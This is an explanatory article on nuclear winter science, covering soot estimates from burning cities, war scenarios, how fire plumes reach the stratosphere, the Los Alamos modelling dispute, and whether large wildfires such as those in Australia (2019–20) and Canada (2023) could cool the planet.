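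Nobody knows how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. According to the National Academies, collapsed buildings may reduce the initial fires by 30 to 40 percent in some cases, and simulations at Los Alamos National Laboratory produced a much weaker fire when they included rubble. But the blast also starts fires and breaks open fire-resistant walls, and ruptured fuel lines can reignite fires that have gone out.

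The emission factor may be the biggest weakness. At 7.7 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel instead of 20, the 180 Tg becomes about 69 Tg and the 6.6 Tg becomes 2.5. With the lower factor and only half the fuel burning, the larger war yields about 35 Tg. But the lower factor isn't clearly right for a whole city, because it comes from burning structures, mostly in experiments with widely varying results. It also leaves out stored petroleum, which supplies a large share of the soot in the estimate by Toon and colleagues.

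### Arsenals and the scenarios of 2025

The world had about 65,000 nuclear weapons in 1985 and about 12,500 in 2023, according to the National Academies. Of the 2023 total, their report lists 500 for China, 290 for France, 225 for Britain, 170 for Pakistan, 160 for India and 50 for North Korea. The United States and Russia held nearly all of the remaining 11,000 or so. China's arsenal is growing and could reach 1,000 by 2030. New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026.

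The committee used these stockpiles to propose four war scenarios as starting points for new research, without assigning a probability to any of them. The last column of the table totals the areas that the review lists as hot enough to catch fire. These totals assume that every explosion is an airburst over flat, open ground and that no burned areas overlap, so the real areas would probably be smaller unless the fires spread.

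| Scenario | Warheads | In or next to cities | City area exposed to igniting heat (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large exchange | 2,000 | 400 | 38,000 |
| Moderate exchange | 400 | 180 | 32,000 |
| Regional war | 150 | 20 | 270 |
| Single demonstration | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The moderate war exposes nearly as much urban area as the large one because it uses bigger weapons near cities. Both burn less than about a tenth of the 380,000 km² burned in the 4,400-weapon war, and this difference in area accounts for most of the difference in soot.

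The committee did not calculate soot for its scenarios, but the formula gives a rough estimate. The large exchange would produce about 3 Tg from cities if they held 20 kg of fuel per square meter, half of it burned, and each kilogram burned produced 7.7 grams of soot. It would produce about 30 Tg if they held 40 kg per square meter, all of it burned, and each kilogram produced 20 grams. The 20 urban explosions in the regional war would produce 1.3 Tg at the 2008 rate of 0.066 Tg each. The 1,600 explosions outside cities in the large exchange would add some smoke, and its surface explosions could throw 5 to 12.5 Tg of fine debris into the stratosphere. This debris is mostly pulverized ground, which absorbs far less sunlight than soot.

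Better maps of urban fuel would narrow these ranges. A National Academies committee found that researchers know less about the fuel in cities, suburbs and industrial areas, which varies greatly around the world, than about the fuel in forests and farmland. A 2021 study of Washington, D.C., found between 3.2 and 37.9 metric tons of fuel per person, depending on land use, while the population method assumes 11 everywhere. The committee recommended that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, coordinate funding for models of urban buildings and their contents.

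## How smoke reaches the stratosphere and stays there

Soot from a burning city can dim the Sun for years only if it rises above the rain. Two research groups modeled the same war between India and Pakistan and estimated similar amounts of soot, about 4 and 5 Tg. Only one group predicts a nuclear winter, largely because they disagree about how high the soot would rise.

### Heat from the fire and heat from condensation

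Air heated by a fire expands as it rises and cools by about 10 °C per kilometer. The surrounding air typically gets colder by only about 6 °C per kilometer, so the plume loses 4 °C of its extra warmth with every kilometer and stops when none is left. The height it gains is

$h = \dfrac{\Delta T}{\Gamma_d - \Gamma_e}$

where $\Delta T$ is the plume's extra warmth at the start, $\Gamma_d$ the rate at which rising dry air cools, and $\Gamma_e$ the rate at which the surrounding air gets colder with height. Each degree is worth 250 meters. In the tropics, where the stratosphere begins at 15 km or higher, a plume that is 1 km up needs to be nearly 60 °C warmer than its surroundings to get there.

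In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps, atmospheric scientists in Berkeley, California, asked whether a burning city could produce such a plume. The National Academies cite their work among the evidence that moisture strongly affects plume height. They began with the calculation above and then added mixing. A plume draws in cool air through its sides, and this dilutes a narrow plume faster than a wide one. With mixing, the warmth required becomes

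$\Delta T = \left(e^{H/\ell} - 1\right)(\Gamma_d - \Gamma_e)\,\ell$

where $H$ is the height still to climb and $\ell$ is a mixing length of about five times the fire's radius. A fire with a radius of 10 km needs a plume about 66 °C warmer than its surroundings, hardly more than without mixing. With a radius of 1 km it needs about 300 °C. The burned area of Hiroshima, 13 km², corresponds to a radius of about 2 km, for which the formula gives roughly 120 °C.

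Tarshish and Romps then simulated how warm the plumes would be above fires releasing between 10 and 100 kilowatts of heat per square meter, the range in published studies of firestorms. With 50 kilowatts, the air 1 km above the ground was at most about 25 °C warmer than its surroundings, give or take 10 °C. The extra warmth was greatest for fires with a radius of about 1 km and fell to about 20 °C for those with a radius of 10 km, because larger fires drew in stronger winds near the ground that carried the heat away faster. Doubling the heat output would raise that 20 °C only to about 32 °C, half of what the plume needs.

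Water vapor can supply the missing heat. Once the plume cools enough, its vapor condenses into cloud droplets, and each gram that condenses warms a kilogram of air by about 2.5 °C. Air at 27 °C and 70 percent relative humidity holds about 16 grams of vapor per kilogram, so condensing all of it would warm the air by about 40 °C. Ordinary thunderstorms reach the top of the troposphere this way, although the air that feeds them starts with at most a tenth of a firestorm plume's extra warmth.

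To test the effect, Tarshish and Romps simulated a fire in initially calm air, with a radius of 2 km and an output of 40 kilowatts per square meter. In dry air the smoke leveled off at about 5 km. In air with 70 percent humidity it reached the base of the stratosphere, which they set at 12 km. They repeated the simulation at ten humidity levels. The smoke always reached the stratosphere's base when humidity was above 50 percent, stopped in the middle of the troposphere at about 40 percent, and behaved much as it did in dry air at 20 percent or less.

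In simulations of dry plumes, Penner and colleagues found in 1986 that the plumes stopped short of the stratosphere, but Small and Heikes found in 1988 that they reached it. Tarshish and Romps tried to reproduce the 1988 result by running their own model in two dimensions, as Small and Heikes had, but the dry plume still stopped short of the stratosphere. They treat the 1988 result as an unexplained outlier.

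Observations of real city firestorms add little evidence on whether smoke reaches the stratosphere. One estimate puts the 1943 Hamburg plume at 9 to 12 km, around the height where the stratosphere begins at that latitude. The height of the Hiroshima plume is too uncertain to use.

How high smoke rises also depends on the fire's shape and the wind. According to the National Academies, a compact fire sends its smoke higher than a line of fire with the same area, because less outside air mixes into the core. Nuclear explosions ignite compact areas, whereas wildfires usually burn along a front. Strong wind, or wind that changes with height, increases the mixing and lowers the plume.

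A pyrocumulonimbus, or pyroCb, is a thundercloud that forms from a fire's heat. *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes a simulation of Australian fires whose smoke rose as high as 16 km. The simulation included both the heat and the water vapor that the fires released, and it reproduced the high plumes observed by satellite. In simulations of extreme fires presented in 2026, pyroCbs formed abruptly once a fire released more than 50 kilowatts of heat per square meter. That threshold probably shifts with the weather, since smoke from the fire that Tarshish and Romps simulated reached the stratosphere at 40 kilowatts per square meter.

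### Losses to rain on the way up

The condensation that lifts the smoke can also wash it out. According to the National Academies, particles between 0.05 and 1 micrometer wide, which include most soot, wash out mainly when cloud droplets form on them.

Dense smoke may reduce its own removal by rain. It contains so many particles for water to condense on that each droplet stays small, and small droplets merge into rain less easily. PyroCbs stand out from ordinary thunderclouds in satellite data because their small droplets and ice crystals reflect an unusually large amount of sunlight.

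Tarshish and Romps did not simulate this loss. They treated soot as a marker that moved with the air and neither formed droplets nor rained out, so their results show how high the plume would rise but not how much soot would reach that height. Penner and colleagues suggested in 1986 that rain could remove much of the soot. The estimate of 5 Tg for a war between India and Pakistan assumes that rain removes 20 percent. If rain removed 80 percent instead, the same fires would deliver about 1.3 Tg.

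### Five thunderclouds on one afternoon

The wildfires of August 12, 2017, in the Pacific Northwest are the best-documented test of these steps. The first pyroCb grew over a fire in Washington state at 2 p.m., and four more followed over British Columbia between 4 and 5:30 p.m. Each was active for one to four hours, and all five had ended within about five hours of the first one's start.

A storm approaching from the Pacific created favorable conditions by bringing moist, unstable air over a deep layer of hot, dry air near the ground. Its winds also intensified the fires. The tops of the Canadian clouds on August 12 reached 11.5 to 12.5 km, above the local base of the stratosphere. At least two pyroCbs had formed in the same area the day before, but they didn't rise as high.

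*Wildfire-driven thunderstorms cause a volcano-like stratospheric injection of smoke* estimates the mass of smoke from satellite measurements taken two days after the injection. The smoke layer covered nearly 800,000 km², was about 1.5 km deep and held 73 to 220 micrograms of smoke per cubic meter. Multiplying these gives 0.09 to 0.26 Tg. The reported range of 0.1 to 0.3 Tg includes about 10 percent more for smoke too deep in the layer for the satellite's laser to detect. The threefold range comes entirely from two assumptions about how smoke scatters and absorbs light. Even the low value is ten times the previous record for a single event, a 2001 fire in Alberta.

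The researchers also estimated from the burned area that the fires emitted 0.02 to 0.26 Tg of smoke that day. Nearly all of it may have reached the stratosphere, with rain removing very little, but the high estimate of emissions and the low estimate of injected smoke allow for a loss of about 60 percent. The stratospheric figure may also include dust, condensed water and particles that formed in the plume.

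### Smoke that sunlight lifts

After the clouds had gone, the smoke kept rising, from 12 to 23 km within two months, according to observations from two satellite instruments reported in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (Yu, Toon and colleagues, 2019). It rose through self-lofting, in which sunlight makes dark smoke rise.

The heating required is modest but has to continue day after day. Air that rises 1 km in the stratosphere cools by about 10 °C as it expands, while the surrounding air is no colder higher up. To climb 11 km, the smoky air therefore had to absorb enough heat to warm it by about 110 °C in total, or just under 2 °C a day. Because it gained this heat gradually, it never had to be very warm. In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, the smoke warmed the air around it by at most 7 °C that August.

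Yu and colleagues estimated the smoke's black carbon content from how fast it rose. They ran a climate model with 0.3 Tg of smoke and varied only the share of black carbon. In two months, the simulated smoke reached 18 km with 1 percent black carbon, 23 km with 2 percent and 25 km with 5 percent. The real smoke reached 23 km, so 2 percent fit best, which amounts to 0.006 Tg of black carbon. Aircraft measurements support the 2 percent figure. Beeler and colleagues cite data from 13 years of pyroCb studies in which the mass of black carbon was 1.6 ± 0.8 percent that of organic matter.

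Self-lofting also changed where the smoke went. In a simulation without solar heating, the smoke drifted quickly toward the pole, where sinking air carried it out of the stratosphere. With 2 percent black carbon, the simulated smoke rose higher and spread farther south, which matched satellite observations.

Scientists had predicted this rise in the 1980s, but nobody had observed it so clearly before 2017. For nuclear winter, the 2017 observations are strong evidence that this mechanism works but weaker evidence for the heights that models predict. City fires would produce about 0.05 Tg of black carbon per weapon, according to Yu and colleagues, roughly eight times as much as all five pyroCbs together. Models predict that this darker smoke would rise to 50 km or more, about twice as high as the Canadian smoke. Nobody has observed smoke this rich in black carbon rising through the stratosphere.

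### The Kuwait oil fires

Self-lofting does not carry smoke into the stratosphere if the smoke starts too low, as the oil fires in Kuwait showed in 1991. Carl Sagan, who helped write the first nuclear winter paper, warned that January that smoke from burning wells could reach the upper atmosphere and damage harvests in South Asia. Iraqi forces then set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke made daytime as dim as dusk and cooled the ground around the Persian Gulf, but aircraft found nearly all of it below about 6 km. It did not spread through the stratosphere or cause worldwide cooling.

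The failure counts against any forecast that infers a change in climate from a large mass of black smoke alone. The fires produced plenty of soot, and the Sun heated it, but the warmed air mixed with its surroundings in the lower troposphere and rain removed the smoke within weeks.

The well fires are much weaker evidence about a city firestorm. Each burning well was a separate fire only a few meters across, and outside air soon diluted its plume. According to the mixing formula, a plume from so narrow a source would have to be impossibly hot to reach the stratosphere. The desert air was also dry, and the wells burned for months instead of releasing their heat in a few hours. A fire 4 km wide in humid air differs in all of these ways. The fires that produced the 2017 pyroCbs resemble it more closely, although they burned wood rather than a city.

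### The Los Alamos dispute

*Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills et al., 2014) models the effects of the 5 Tg of soot in the 100-weapon scenario for India and Pakistan. In the model, the soot rose into the stratosphere by self-lofting, spread around the globe and caused severe cooling.

Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to calculate how soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), they simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, then passed the soot to a model of the whole Earth system. They found only limited and short-lived temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic. The fires released about 4 Tg of carbon, but most of it did not stay in the air, according to Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could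 Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019). One outside estimate, based on a simulation that included rubble, is that about 6 percent of the soot entered the stratosphere within the first 40 minutes, which would be about a quarter of a teragram.

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the disagreement to how each group treated the source of the soot and the kind of fire. Alan Robock's group, whose members had worked on the 5 Tg scenario, made similar points in a 2019 published comment. They calculated that the burning area in the Los Alamos simulation held only about 9.1 kg of fuel per square meter and objected that no firestorm had formed. They also noted that the large smoke clouds above wildfires are moist, whereas the Los Alamos plume rose through dry air.

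The objection that the fuel load is too low has some merit, because even an average American city holds more, at 14 to 21 kg per square meter. But the load implied by the 5 Tg scenario, about 320 kg per square meter, is too high. The two groups' fuel loads differ by a factor of about 35, and a typical target's load would probably fall between them.

The Los Alamos team replied the same year with new simulations. One had about 40 kg of fuel per square meter, roughly the threshold for a firestorm, and another had 726 kg per square meter. The second was clearly a firestorm, with winds of nearly 180 meters per second, but the team still did not find a large increase in the soot reaching the stratosphere. They argued that the soot most relevant to climate rises during the short phase when thin, fast-burning fuel is alight, and that thicker material then burns or smolders too weakly to lift much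 soot that high. They also regarded pyroCbs as exceptional cases that may not apply to cities.

These new simulations addressed the objection about fuel much better than the one about moisture, because they still left out the heat released when water vapor condenses. Tarshish and Romps later copied the Los Alamos temperature profile and estimated the fire's size and heat from the published results. In their simulation, described earlier, the smoke reached the stratosphere only in humid air, so moisture made the difference even with the low fuel load.

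Wagman and colleagues (2020), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another American weapons laboratory, reached a more conditional answer in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They simulated individual plumes and fed the resulting soot into a climate model. By varying the fuel load, they varied the heat of the fire from 10 to 160 kilowatts per square meter. The weaker fires sent smoke only 2 to 4 km up and had a negligible effect on climate. The stronger ones put more smoke into the upper troposphere, where it could loft itself higher, and the effect on climate grew with the amount. When the simulation left out the heat released by condensation, soot collected at about 8 km instead of 15 km. Halving the moisture also kept the smoke considerably lower, while weaker winds let it rise higher.

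Redfern and colleagues (2021) simulated fires in the Los Alamos weather conditions with moisture added, but none became a firestorm. Their model could not represent a city, so they used heavy logging debris as fuel. The debris burned up within minutes across the ignited area, leaving a much weaker fire around the edge. Their study shows how moisture and wind affect a plume, but not what a lasting fire across a whole district would do.

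| Study | Fire | Air | Where the smoke went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | about 9 kg of fuel per m² | dry | mostly the lower atmosphere, with about 6% in the stratosphere after 40 minutes |
| Los Alamos reply, 2019 | 40 and 726 kg of fuel per m² | dry | not much more in the stratosphere |
| Wagman and colleagues, 2020 | 10 to 160 kW per m² | typical moisture, and variations | 2 to 4 km for weaker fires, about 15 km for strong ones |
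| Redfern and colleagues, 2021 | logging debris, no firestorm | dry and moist, with varied wind | several kilometers higher with moisture |
| Tarshish and Romps, 2022 | 40 kW per m², 2 km radius | calm, 0 to 90% humidity | 5 km when dry, 12 km at 70% humidity |

Moisture appears to explain most of the difference in plume height for a given fire. Simulations that switch condensation on and off for the same fire consistently show this, so the dry Los Alamos results are a poor guide to humid cities. Fuel determines whether the fire burns strongly enough, for long enough, to start a deep cloud. These findings don't establish that 5 Tg of soot would reach the stratosphere, because some of the 100 fires would burn in drier or windier weather or with too little fuel, and nobody has convincingly simulated how much soot the clouds would wash out of the other plumes.

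A plume model simulates minutes or hours, while self-lofting takes days to weeks, so the share of soot in the stratosphere after 40 minutes is not the final share. Smoke that the plume leaves just below the stratosphere may still climb into it, but smoke left at 3 km will probably rain out.

### What decides how long the soot stays

Once smoke is in the stratosphere, its residence time depends mainly on its height and latitude, the size of its particles and the chemistry that destroys them. The Canadian smoke had a residence time of about 150 days. Yu and colleagues got about 250 days in a model that included only transport and mixing. They attribute the difference to reactions, driven by sunlight and ozone, that slowly destroy the organic part of the smoke. After eight months, about 20 percent of the smoke would remain with the shorter residence time and 38 percent with the longer one.

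This explanation fits the satellite data but is not fully settled. If reactions remove organic matter and leave black carbon behind, the smoke should get darker with age. The measurements that Beeler and colleagues cite show a constant ratio between the two across plumes of different ages, but the values scatter by about half the average, which could hide a moderate change.

Organic smoke lasted for months in 2017, so it could add to the early darkness of a nuclear winter. Most nuclear winter studies had left it out because researchers assumed that sunlight would destroy it quickly. But organic material would also make the smoke less dark per gram, and so slower to rise, than the pure black carbon in some simulations. Brian Toon, who worked on the study by Yu and colleagues, said in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019), a University of Colorado Boulder news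 release, that the cooling might be somewhat shorter than models had predicted.

City soot should last much longer than wildfire smoke if it rises as high as the models predict. Robock and colleagues explain that strong subtropical sunlight lifts it into the high stratosphere, where removal is slow. Mills and colleagues found a residence time of 8.7 years in that scenario, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. After five years, 56 percent of the soot would remain if the longest of these times is correct, and 29 percent if the shortest is. For the much larger injection of 150 Tg, a model that let particles clump together gave a residence time of only 3.5 years.

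The National Academies identify two opposing errors in estimates of how long smoke stays in the stratosphere. The atmospheric model behind several of the nuclear studies moves air through much of the stratosphere faster than observations suggest, which would make its residence times too short. Assuming that the smoke is pure black carbon makes them too long. Which error is larger depends on the makeup of city smoke, which is unknown.

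*The Dynamics of Megafire Smoke Plumes in Climate Models* (2022) simulated the smoke of one very large wildfire on grids ranging from coarse to fine. Earlier work used grids too coarse to represent the plume accurately, which distorted both its rise and its spread.

The National Academies conclude that atmospheric models can predict plume height fairly well if they include moisture and use a fine enough grid. The fire inputs are less reliable, because models of ignition and spread often cannot supply the right size, duration and heat output, especially for cities. Many climate studies do not simulate the smoke's initial rise and instead place the soot just below the stratosphere, from where it quickly rises the rest of the way.

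The review's summary calls rainout, the removal of smoke particles by clouds and rain, a "major unknown." Simulating smoke chemistry, cloud droplets and rain together takes too much computation for most plume models, and few measurements exist to check the models that do it. The committee recommends sampling pyroCbs from aircraft and satellites and testing the models against the data.

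## Whether wildfires alone could cool the planet

The theory of nuclear winter began with forest fires. In *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War* (1982), the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks assumed that a nuclear war would burn a million square kilometers of forest, an area about the size of Egypt. Later writers usually give their smoke estimate as 200 to 400 Tg.

Fires that consume 22 to 53 metric tons of fuel per hectare would burn 2,200 to 5,300 Tg across a million square kilometers (100 million hectares). The Australian fires of 2019–20 consumed about 47 tons per hectare, or about 350 Tg of vegetation on 7.4 million hectares. With the emission factor that the National Academies used for those fires, 18.5 grams of fine particles per kilogram of fuel, the million square kilometers would produce 41 to 98 Tg of smoke, about a quarter of the 1982 estimate.

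Only a small part of that smoke is black carbon. A share of 2 to 2.5 percent best explains how the Australian smoke rose, and at that share each kilogram of fuel yields a little under 0.5 grams of black carbon. Rounding up to 0.5 grams gives a total of 1.1 to 2.7 Tg before rain removes any of it. The share is uncertain, and Damany-Pearce, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Australian wildfires cause the largest stratospheric warming since Pinatubo*, assumed 5.4 percent based on aircraft measurements, which would roughly double both ends of that range.

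These numbers help explain why research turned from forests to cities. The first nuclear winter paper assumed that cities would burn about as much fuel as the upper figure for the forests. But it estimated 46 Tg of black carbon, about 17 times as much as from the forests, because city fuels give off darker smoke. City fires in a war would also start within hours of one another over compact areas, whatever the season.

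Fires already burn about as much plant matter every year as Crutzen and Birks imagined. According to *State of wildfires 2023-2024*, fires covered 3.9 million square kilometers between March 2023 and February 2024 and released 2.4 billion metric tons of carbon, which corresponds to roughly 4,800 Tg of vegetation. Much of that area is African savannah, where light fuels burn in the same places year after year. The total mass burned is a poor guide to cooling because the smoke is released over twelve months and mostly stays low enough for rain to remove it.

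### Australia, 2019–20

The Australian fire season put more smoke into the stratosphere than any other observed by satellite. The fires burned for about seven months, but nearly all of the smoke that reached the stratosphere arrived on December 29–31 and January 4, according to Zhang, Solomon and colleagues (2024) in *Investigating the vertical extent of the 2023 summer Canadian wildfire impacts*. They put the burned area at about 5.8 million hectares, somewhat below the 7.4 million in other sources. *Quantifying the impact of wildfire smoke on solar photovoltaic generation in Australia* gives 24.3 million, probably because that figure includes grassland and savannah across the whole continent.

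Damany-Pearce and colleagues estimated from satellite measurements that the stratosphere held 0.81 Tg of this smoke at its peak. Earlier estimates ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 Tg. The fire clouds lifted the smoke to as much as 16 km, and heating from sunlight then raised part of it to about 35 km. The heated smoke set the air around it spinning, and the largest vortex lasted more than two months. It kept the smoke inside concentrated, so sunlight continued to warm it strongly. *Smoke-charged vortex doubles hemispheric aerosol in the middle stratosphere* reproduced the rise in a model and found that the smoke nearly doubled the mass of particles in the Southern Hemisphere's middle stratosphere.

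Stocker, Ladstädter and Steiner (2021), in *Observing the climate impact of large wildfires on stratospheric temperature*, measured stratospheric temperatures from the way the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites, and found that air inside the plume was up to 10 °C warmer than normal. Over the following months, the lower stratosphere was up to 3.5 °C warmer at around 35 degrees south, compared with about 1 °C warmer in northern mid-latitudes after the North American fires of August 2017.

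The lower stratosphere warmed by about 0.7 °C, averaged over nearly the whole globe, between November 2019 and early 2020. To test whether the smoke was responsible, Damany-Pearce and colleagues ran ten pairs of climate simulations that differed only in whether they included the smoke and the ozone loss that followed it. The simulated warming was 0.65 °C. This close match is strong evidence that the smoke caused the warming, although the model failed to reproduce the full cooling of the stratosphere later in 2020.

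None of this measures cooling at the ground. Air in the stratosphere is thin, so a little absorbed sunlight warms it a lot. The simulations also held sea temperatures fixed, so the oceans could not cool, and the model is unsuitable for estimating a global drop in surface temperature.

The smoke's optical depth peaked at around 0.015 between 20 and 70 degrees south. In the model, the smoke scattered 86 percent of the light it intercepted and absorbed the rest. If a fifth of the scattered light went back up, the ground under the smoke lost about 0.5 percent of its sunlight. That loss averages roughly 0.2 watts per square meter over the globe, about a twentieth of the peak loss after Pinatubo. Cooling that small and brief would be hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

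### Canada, 2023

Canada's 2023 fire season burned far more land than Australia's without having a much larger effect on the stratosphere. Zhang and colleagues put the Canadian area at more than 15 million hectares, over seven times the average for 1983–2022. Khaykin, Bekki and colleagues (2025), in *Stratospheric impact of the anomalous 2023 Canadian wildfires*, give 18.2 million. They also calculated from satellite data that the fires radiated about 200 terawatt-hours of energy, compared with 135 for the Australian season, and counted 142 pyroCbs, the thunderclouds that fires create.

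Yet the 2023 smoke barely entered the stratosphere. Zhang and colleagues looked for hydrogen cyanide, a gas that comes mainly from burning vegetation, and found it no more than about 2 km above the base of the stratosphere. In 2017, smoke had left traces above 20 km. Khaykin and colleagues found most of the 2023 smoke between 9 and 12 km, where airliners cruise. Airliners carrying instruments on transatlantic routes met polluted air about three times as often as usual.

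Khaykin and colleagues estimate that 0.07 to 0.13 Tg of smoke crossed into the stratosphere. They scaled this up from one satellite instrument's figure of 0.03 to 0.06 Tg, because that instrument detected less than half as much smoke in this layer as a second one did. The true mass could be higher still, because the calculation covers only the three largest episodes and the decline of particles left from a 2022 volcanic eruption hid some of the increase. Even so, these fires burned more than twice the area of the Australian fires but sent up perhaps a tenth as much smoke.

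The smoke's route upward explains much of the difference. Of the many Canadian pyroCbs between May and July, only a cluster in Alberta on May 5 left a measurable amount of smoke in the stratosphere. In August and September, most of the smoke rose in warm conveyor belts, the broad streams of rising air in mid-latitude storms. A pyroCb lifts smoke to the stratosphere in hours, but a conveyor belt takes two to four days, and the smoke mixes with clean air along the way. The smoke that arrived was too thin for sunlight to heat it enough to rise further.

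Observations of three plumes fit the idea that smoke has to arrive in a concentrated mass to lift itself, though three are too few to establish a threshold. For each plume, Khaykin and colleagues calculated the ratio of the light that particles removed from a beam to the light that air molecules removed. The ratio peaked at 21 in the Alberta plume, which slowly sank. It reached 41 in smoke from two Siberian pyroCbs that June, which rose, and 74 in the smoke of August 2017, which climbed to 23 km.

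### What a million square kilometers would send up

Burning a million square kilometers would take the equivalent of five and a half to seven of Canada's record fire seasons at once. The share of smoke that reaches the stratosphere matters even more than the area burned. In the Australian fires, that share was about 15 percent. If the Canadian fires consumed 22 to 53 tons of fuel per hectare, they produced about 6 to 18 Tg of smoke, of which only 0.4 to 2 percent reached the stratosphere.

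The table gives results for three shares of the 41 to 98 Tg of smoke from a million square kilometers. The last column is a rough estimate for smoke spread evenly around the globe. It uses the extinction value Khaykin and colleagues assumed, 4.5 square meters per gram, and the same scattering as the Australian estimate above.

| Share reaching the stratosphere | All smoke (Tg) | Black carbon (Tg) | Sunlight lost at the surface (W/m²) |
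|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in Canada | 0.4–1 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.2–0.4 |
| 15%, as in Australia | 6–15 | 0.2–0.4 | 3–6 |
| 100%, with no losses | 41–98 | 1.1–2.7 | 17–38 |

With the Canadian share, the fires would affect the stratosphere about as much as the real Australian season did, despite burning more than thirteen times the area. With the Australian share, the loss of sunlight would be similar to Pinatubo's peak of 4 watts per square meter. The loss would match the 15 watts per square meter that Robock and colleagues simulated for 5 Tg of soot only if most of the smoke was not washed out by rain.

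Most of this dimming would come from the paler organic part of the smoke, so counting black carbon alone would understate the effect of forest fires. The two models the National Academies compared imply that 6 to 15 Tg of organic smoke would have the same effect as 0.4 to 4 Tg of black carbon.

The dimming would also be short. If the smoke had the same 150-day residence time as the 2017 smoke, 9 percent of it would remain after a year, compared with 47 percent of volcanic sulfate with a residence time of 16 months. The highest Australian smoke lasted about twice as long as the 2017 smoke. At that rate, about 30 percent would remain after a year. Because the oceans cool slowly, a few months of dimming would lower temperatures less than two years of the same dimming.

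### Counting fire storms

Observers have now recorded enough pyroCbs to check the estimate another way. *Worldwide Pyrocumulonimbus Inventory Reveals the Frequency, Variability, and Stratospheric Impact* (Peterson, Berman and colleagues, 2023) lists 546 confirmed events for 2013 to 2021. An expanded version lists 761 for 2013 to 2023, or about 69 a year. BBC Science Focus' *Deadly 'fire thunderstorms' are forming across the US* gives a count of 169 for 2023 alone, so Canada had most of that year's events.

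The inventory includes only clouds that stay attached to a fire and have tops cold enough for water droplets to freeze on their own. A cloud can meet these criteria without reaching the stratosphere. Khaykin and colleagues, citing the study behind the expanded inventory, report that most pyroCbs put no smoke there directly.

The five pyroCbs of August 12, 2017, were among the exceptions, but together they delivered only 0.002 to 0.006 Tg of black carbon. Reaching 5 Tg would take roughly 800 to 2,500 such days, or 4,000 to 12,500 pyroCbs of that strength. The Australian outbreak delivered more, but it would still take about 200 outbreaks of that size to reach 5 Tg.

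The events would also have to come close together, because the smoke from the first ones disappears while later ones are adding more. If injections continue at a steady rate, the mass aloft levels off at

$M = R\,\tau$

where $R$ is the mass added per unit of time and $\tau$ the residence time. Suppose that an event like August 2017 happened every week, all year round, and each added 0.2 Tg of smoke. With a residence time of 150 days, the stratosphere would hold about 4.3 Tg of smoke, including less than 0.1 Tg of black carbon. The black carbon could build up further if it outlasts the organic matter, but even with a residence time of five years it would level off at about 1 Tg.

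PyroCbs still supply 10 to 25 percent of the black carbon and organic particles in the lower stratosphere, according to *Pyrocumulonimbus affect average stratospheric aerosol composition* (2023), which draws on 13 years of aircraft observations. If these storms become larger or more frequent as the climate warms, they could dominate trends in stratospheric particles. The stratosphere normally holds little smoke, so any increase would start from a very low level.

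### Why forests rarely burn all at once

Forests cover more than 40 million square kilometers, about 31 percent of the world's land, so a million square kilometers is only about 2 percent of them. There are enough trees to produce the smoke, but most forest is too damp to burn fiercely at any given time, and the forest that is dry enough also needs the right weather overhead.

Drought contributed to both record seasons. Southeastern Australia had stayed dry enough for severe fire longer than at any time in the previous 30 years. Canada was 2.2 °C warmer in 2023 than the 1991–2020 average, and stationary weather systems prolonged the fire weather. Such conditions can cover a region or even much of a country, but they are unlikely to occur in all of the world's large forests at the same time.

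Tall fire clouds also need moist, unstable air above hot, dry air, as in August 2017. In Australia, a slow succession of weather fronts maintained these conditions for about two days at the end of December 2019. The fires kept burning afterward but produced no more pyroCbs until the conditions returned on January 4. Even then, only three of the 35 fires that were spreading explosively produced them. The western United States had a record number of large fires in 2020 but no outbreak on the Australian scale, because few suitable weather systems passed over the fires. According to Khaykin and colleagues, it is still poorly understood which combinations of fire and weather produce the largest smoke injections.

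The timing of fire seasons also spreads the smoke out. The main fire seasons in northern and southern forests are about six months apart, and with a residence time of 150 days, only 30 percent of the smoke from one season remains by the middle of the next. Within a season, dense smoke may keep more fire clouds from forming by shading and cooling the ground downwind.

Burned forest cannot supply the same fuel again until it regrows, so a very large fire year reduces what the following years can emit. This limit is fairly weak from one season to the next. The Australian fires burned at least a fifth of the forest in the affected region, which left most of it for another bad season. The limit matters more over several years, because keeping the sky dark would require new forest to burn every few months.

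### Direct damage

A fire season far too small to cool the planet can still do severe ecological harm. Burning a million square kilometers of forest would deprive surviving animals of shelter and food, and the old trees that many species rely on would take decades to return. The Australian fires killed 33 people directly. *Quantifying the impact of wildfire smoke on solar photovoltaic generation in Australia* cites an estimate that their smoke caused another 417 deaths in eastern Australia.

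The carbon dioxide from the fires would warm the climate after the smoke had gone. Burning 2,200 to 5,300 Tg of fuel would release 4 to 10 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide. All of the world's fires released over 8 billion tons between March 2024 and February 2025, according to the European Space Agency's summary *Climate change linked to record wildfire extremes worldwide*. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate of 0.45 °C per trillion tons, the carbon dioxide from these fires would add less than a hundredth of a degree of warming. Regrowth would gradually take the carbon back, unless the forest failed to recover.

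Soot that lands on snow and ice darkens them, so they absorb more sunlight and melt sooner, which works against the cooling from smoke overhead. *Forest canopy interactions with aerosols* (Durand, Lintunen and Ezhova, 2025) reports that small amounts of smoke residue in forests can help plants grow by supplying nitrogen, while large amounts slow their growth. Ash and soot help the seeds of some species germinate and hinder others.

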